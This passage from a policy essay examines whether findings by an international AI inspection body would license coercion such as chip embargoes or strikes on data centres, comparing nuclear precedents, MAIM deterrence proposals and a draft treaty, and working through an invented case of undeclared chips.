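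Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for answering complaints, hoping that parties will wait for a ruling before they act, but nothing obliges them to. They argue that an explicit threat deters better than an implicit one and lets them write in limits, including a ban on using Protective Actions for annexation or regime change. The precedents they cite are not reassuring, because the Security Council had refused to declare a material breach before the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and most lawyers judged the June 2025 strikes on Iran unlawful.

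States outside the agreement would face penalties without being accused of anything. Article VI sets a "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to them. Before withdrawing, a state must hand over or disable its large clusters, and it could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival powers to sabotage any AI project that seems to threaten their survival, without relying on an international body to make a finding. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". Hendrycks and Khoja defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Their main example of a trigger is a state letting a huge fleet of AIs design the next generation of AI without human direction. Its rivals would start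 with milder sabotage and could escalate to physical attacks. Minimal versions of MAIM need no treaty, and more stable ones would add inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare such sabotage to the American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear work. They think norms will change as governments grasp the danger, and that states will then not find it difficult to justify an attack to their own citizens or to other countries. They also expect that if a rival hardens its data centres and rejects demands for transparency, this will provide "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Governments reasoned in the same way about Iran and Syria, but in those cases an inspectorate examined the suspicion and a vote was held before any finding was made.

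MIRI, the institute that produced the draft agreement, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that outsiders could not see when a state had crossed the line, because AI's share of research grows gradually. It adds that states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe. It also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project.

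Critics at RAND, an American research organisation, think the threats themselves are dangerous. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns that a state with poor intelligence about a rival's progress might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence makes a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM. That is true, but it is also a good reason to want an independent source of facts, which the minimal versions of MAIM lack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack, MAIM would depend on threats of missile strikes.

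RAND has also published alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

In a 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if "intelligence says" that a country outside the agreement is building one. National intelligence alone would trigger the strike. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he accepts that a treaty invokes force but wants that force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

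The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. According to its preamble, the treaty's stability depends on verifying every party's compliance. This later position fits better with an international finding. A government cannot predict or avoid an air strike if the evidence is secret and only the attacker has judged it.

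### The licensing argument with chips in place of uranium

The licensing argument assumes that people see whoever makes the finding as impartial. On Thompson's theory, a joint verdict from the United States and China should be very informative because they agree on so little. But they also share an interest in keeping everyone else from building advanced AI, so when they accuse a third state, outsiders may see the leading producers shutting out a competitor. The evidence would look suspect for the same reason, since Scher and colleagues rely mainly on governments' intelligence services to find secret projects. An elected board with its own inspectors would be more convincing.

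The next premise is that a finding turns one state's complaint into one that many states share. In the nuclear cases, almost every government already agreed that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous, and they argued about whether the accused state was seeking them. Governments have not agreed on what is dangerous about AI. The draft agreement tries to settle this by declaring that superintelligence anywhere is a threat to every party. A government will treat an illegal training run as its own problem if it believes this, but otherwise it will see only that another country exceeded a limit on chips.

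Whether a finding would make coercion easier depends on the kind of coercion. Covert sabotage needs no public justification, because nobody admits to it. A chip embargo needs only a few participants, since TSMC dominates the most advanced chips and two or three companies dominate the memory they use. Washington can directly press the few governments whose help it needs. An embargo on Iranian oil depended on many more governments, so a finding that could persuade the doubtful ones was more useful.

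A finding might matter more for open attacks. Delaney observes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that cyberattacks between rivals are already normal, but missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. A government would therefore need to give more justification for bombing a data centre than for bombing an enrichment plant. It might still attack without a finding, as attackers of nuclear plants have done.

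Coercers would probably cite a finding if they had one, since doing so has no downside. But they could also act without one, as the American letters on Iran show. Even the public statement that Article XII requires from an attacker need not mention a finding.

If the Executive Council recommended strikes under the draft agreement, many governments would take that as permission. Its legal authority to permit them would be doubtful, because the UN Charter's ban on force overrides other treaties, and a state that never joined the agreement has not consented to its terms. Article XII invokes self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, but it extends that right to "pre-emptive actions" against a technology that nobody has yet built, which goes well beyond most readings of an imminent attack.

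### Findings against the strong and the weak

The United States and China lead the world in AI, and each can veto any Security Council action against itself. In the nuclear system, the IAEA Board can find a state noncompliant even if a permanent member protects it. The draft agreement would let either country veto the finding as well as the punishment. Findings would then be made mainly against weaker states, and the two countries most able to build dangerous AI would have an exemption like the one that critics of the NPT complain about.

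Mutual vulnerability might restrain those two anyway. Frontier data centres are huge, hot and hard to bury, so each power could probably wreck many of the other's. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes such a standoff as stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to sabotage it. Delaney gives this dynamic only about a 25 per cent chance of slowing AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that it then attacks effectively, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down.

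Chip supply is another possible restraint. American companies depend on Taiwan's chips and must replace them every few years, so a cut in supply would soon hurt them. China is building its own supply chain, which weakens this restraint on it. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of their draft. Each power could install switches that let it permanently shut off the other's chips, or manufacturers could build in locks that stop a chip from working unless several countries keep approving its licence.

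These restraints may well work, but they depend little on a finding. A power that fears sabotage is deterred by its rival's hackers and missiles, and a vote is unlikely to make Taiwan withhold chips from the United States, which it relies on for protection. The restraints also don't help a middle power, which can neither threaten American data centres nor withhold chips from China. Strong states might behave well under such a system, but it would still treat them differently from other states.

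### An accusation without an international finder

In September 2026, in the same week that the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies call distillation a legitimate technique in general but "malicious" in this case, because the companies used proxies and shared accounts to get around American firms' restrictions. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and listed the models that each had targeted.

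The rules the agencies accuse the companies of breaking are mainly American companies' terms of use. No treaty forbids distillation, so an international AI body would have had nothing to rule on. The agencies link the Chinese government to the conduct only in hedged terms, such as "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to Reuters, Chinese officials had in talks that July defended distillation as a standard technique.

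An independent fact-finder would have questioned some of the details. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of those they list is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, after that period had ended and eight months after DeepSeek released R1. The models they say Moonshot copied include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and modify for free. Later versions of DeepSeek's models may explain the dates, and small errors would not disprove the main charge. But there is no neutral body to which a reader who doubts the agencies, or a Chinese company that wants to clear its name, can turn.

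The agencies' immediate recommendations were defensive. They advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive and share intelligence with each other. They also called for a coordinated response that includes allied nations. The United States would not need a finding to impose sanctions that it can enforce alone, just as it did not need one to restore sanctions on Iran in 2018. Whether allies join in will better show how far other states will act on an accusation that rests on American authority.

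### A body that could clear a suspect

A finding can help a coercer, but a trusted inspection body could also hinder one. Delaney thinks rivals who cannot confirm each other's compliance will feel pressure to break an agreement first, and that good verification would ease this pressure. An inspectors' report could also correct the kind of poor intelligence that worries Rehman and colleagues before anyone acts on it.

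*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further, arguing that an agreement on superintelligence would probably need little enforcement. If leaders understood how dangerous a race was to all of them, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". An AI body would then mainly provide reassurance. The argument depends on leaders being rational and sharing a view of the danger, and Scher and colleagues concede that in 2025 the American and Chinese governments were not worried enough to stop.

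The nuclear record suggests that a clean report influences bystanders more than attackers. Iraq's good standing with the IAEA helped it win a unanimous condemnation of Israel in 1981, but only after Israel had destroyed the reactor. ElBaradei's report of March 2003 gave the war's opponents a strong argument but did not stop the invasion. An AI body would also issue fewer clean reports, because its inspectors would often be unable to establish what a set of chips had done. It could still clear a suspect of a specific charge, for instance by confirming that a particular building held no AI chips.

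### An invented case: 2,000 undeclared chips

Suppose an AI agency has a board of 35 elected members who decide by simple majority, and its member states must declare any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Arvenia, an invented middle power without nuclear weapons, has 2,000 undeclared H100s in its national weather centre. They would cost about $60 million at 2025 prices and could reach the draft agreement's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in six days.

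A hostile neighbour traces the shipment and tells the agency. Arvenia answers that the chips are for forecasting storms and that an official forgot to register them. It lets inspectors in after three weeks, by which time the centre has deleted its early logs. The inspectors count the chips, find forecasting software, and report that they cannot establish what else has run there. The board finds Arvenia noncompliant for failing to declare the cluster and states that the agency cannot verify that no prohibited training took place. The vote is 18 to 6, with 11 abstentions.

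Nobody can seriously dispute the failure to declare. The statement about training describes only what the inspectors don't know. Even the draft agreement's presumption that illegal development aims at superintelligence would not apply, because the presumption requires a breach of the training limits and nobody has shown one. The neighbour nonetheless announces that the agency has exposed a secret superintelligence programme, and calls for a chip embargo. A month later, the neighbour bombs the weather centre and claims self-defence.

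An invented case cannot show what findings do, but the four tests show what evidence to look for:

1. *Did the neighbour cite the finding?* It did, and inaccurately. It would matter more if it had quoted the vote beforehand to ask for something, such as permission to fly through another country's airspace.
2. *Did others become more accepting?* The 18 states that voted in favour may have been hostile to Arvenia already. The ones to watch are the 17 that did not, especially any that export chips. If one of them had refused an embargo before the vote and joined it afterwards, citing the inspectors, that would be good evidence of a licensing role.
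3. *Would it have happened anyway?* If the neighbour's air force had rehearsed the raid before the inspectors arrived, the finding was probably a pretext for the bombing. It could still have been necessary for the embargo.
4. *Did similar coercion occur without a finding?* The United States has restricted AI chip sales to dozens of countries with no international finding against them. For the bombing, the nearest matches are the Israeli raids on Osirak and Dair Alzour, which also came without one.

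Judging by the nuclear record, the finding would probably help the embargo a little, and the neighbour would cite it briefly in its Article 51 letter. If inspectors found the same 2,000 chips in an undeclared building in China or the United States, the board might still pass the resolution, but no neighbour would bomb the building.

### Safeguards against misuse

The easiest safeguard is to state in the finding that it permits no use of force. Arvenia's neighbour could omit that sentence when quoting the resolution, as governments in 2025 omitted the Board's support for diplomacy, but its critics would at least have an agreed text to quote back. The board could do more good by also recording what the inspectors did not find, since a claim that the agency had exposed a superintelligence programme would then contradict the document it relied on. Scher and colleagues' draft instead lets the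 Executive Council recommend force.

An expiry date on a finding could have helped in Iraq's case, and it suits AI well because chips and training methods age quickly. The draft agreement already has a similar rule for emergencies, when the Director-General can tighten a training threshold but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. A finding against Arvenia could likewise lapse after a year without a new vote. Because the invented board decides by majority, no power friendly to Arvenia could veto the renewal.

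Arvenia would also need a way to clear its name sooner, but Article XI of the draft has no step for closing a case. Protective Actions must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ended, but if certification requires consensus, an attacking state that sits on the Executive Council could withhold it. A better rule would let the agency's head report that a state has corrected its breach and close the case unless a majority objects within a fixed time. Because deleted logs can't be recovered, the test would have to be whether the chips are now declared and monitored, and Arvenia would not have to prove what they were used for before.

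How much a larger majority would protect against divided votes depends on how it is counted. If the IAEA required two thirds of the votes cast, every contested noncompliance finding it has made would still have passed, including the one against Syria, which passed by 17 to 6. If it required two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, the findings against Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993 would still have passed, but those against Iran in 2005 and 2025 and Syria in 2011 would have failed. The stricter rule would therefore have prevented the finding that Israel cited in 2025, and also the one against Syria, whose government had almost certainly built a secret reactor. It would also spare Arvenia, regardless of what the weather centre had been doing.

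Protecting inspected sites is the hardest safeguard to fit into the current proposals. The draft agreement requires each state to register the location, type and quantity of the chips in its large clusters, and gives everything the inspectors learn to the United States and China. It gathers chips into fewer places partly because these are "easier to surveil and disable". Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should build data centres in remote places, which would save lives in an attack but leave the machines exposed. All of these proposals treat vulnerability as a source of stability, but it gives a government like Arvenia's a strong reason not to declare its chips.

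A treaty could instead forbid attacks on any declared site that inspectors can enter freely, and withdraw the protection if the state shuts them out. India and Pakistan signed a simpler agreement in 1988, under which they promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations and exchange lists of them every January. A promise not to attack AI sites would matter most from the United States and China, which would hold everyone's lists.
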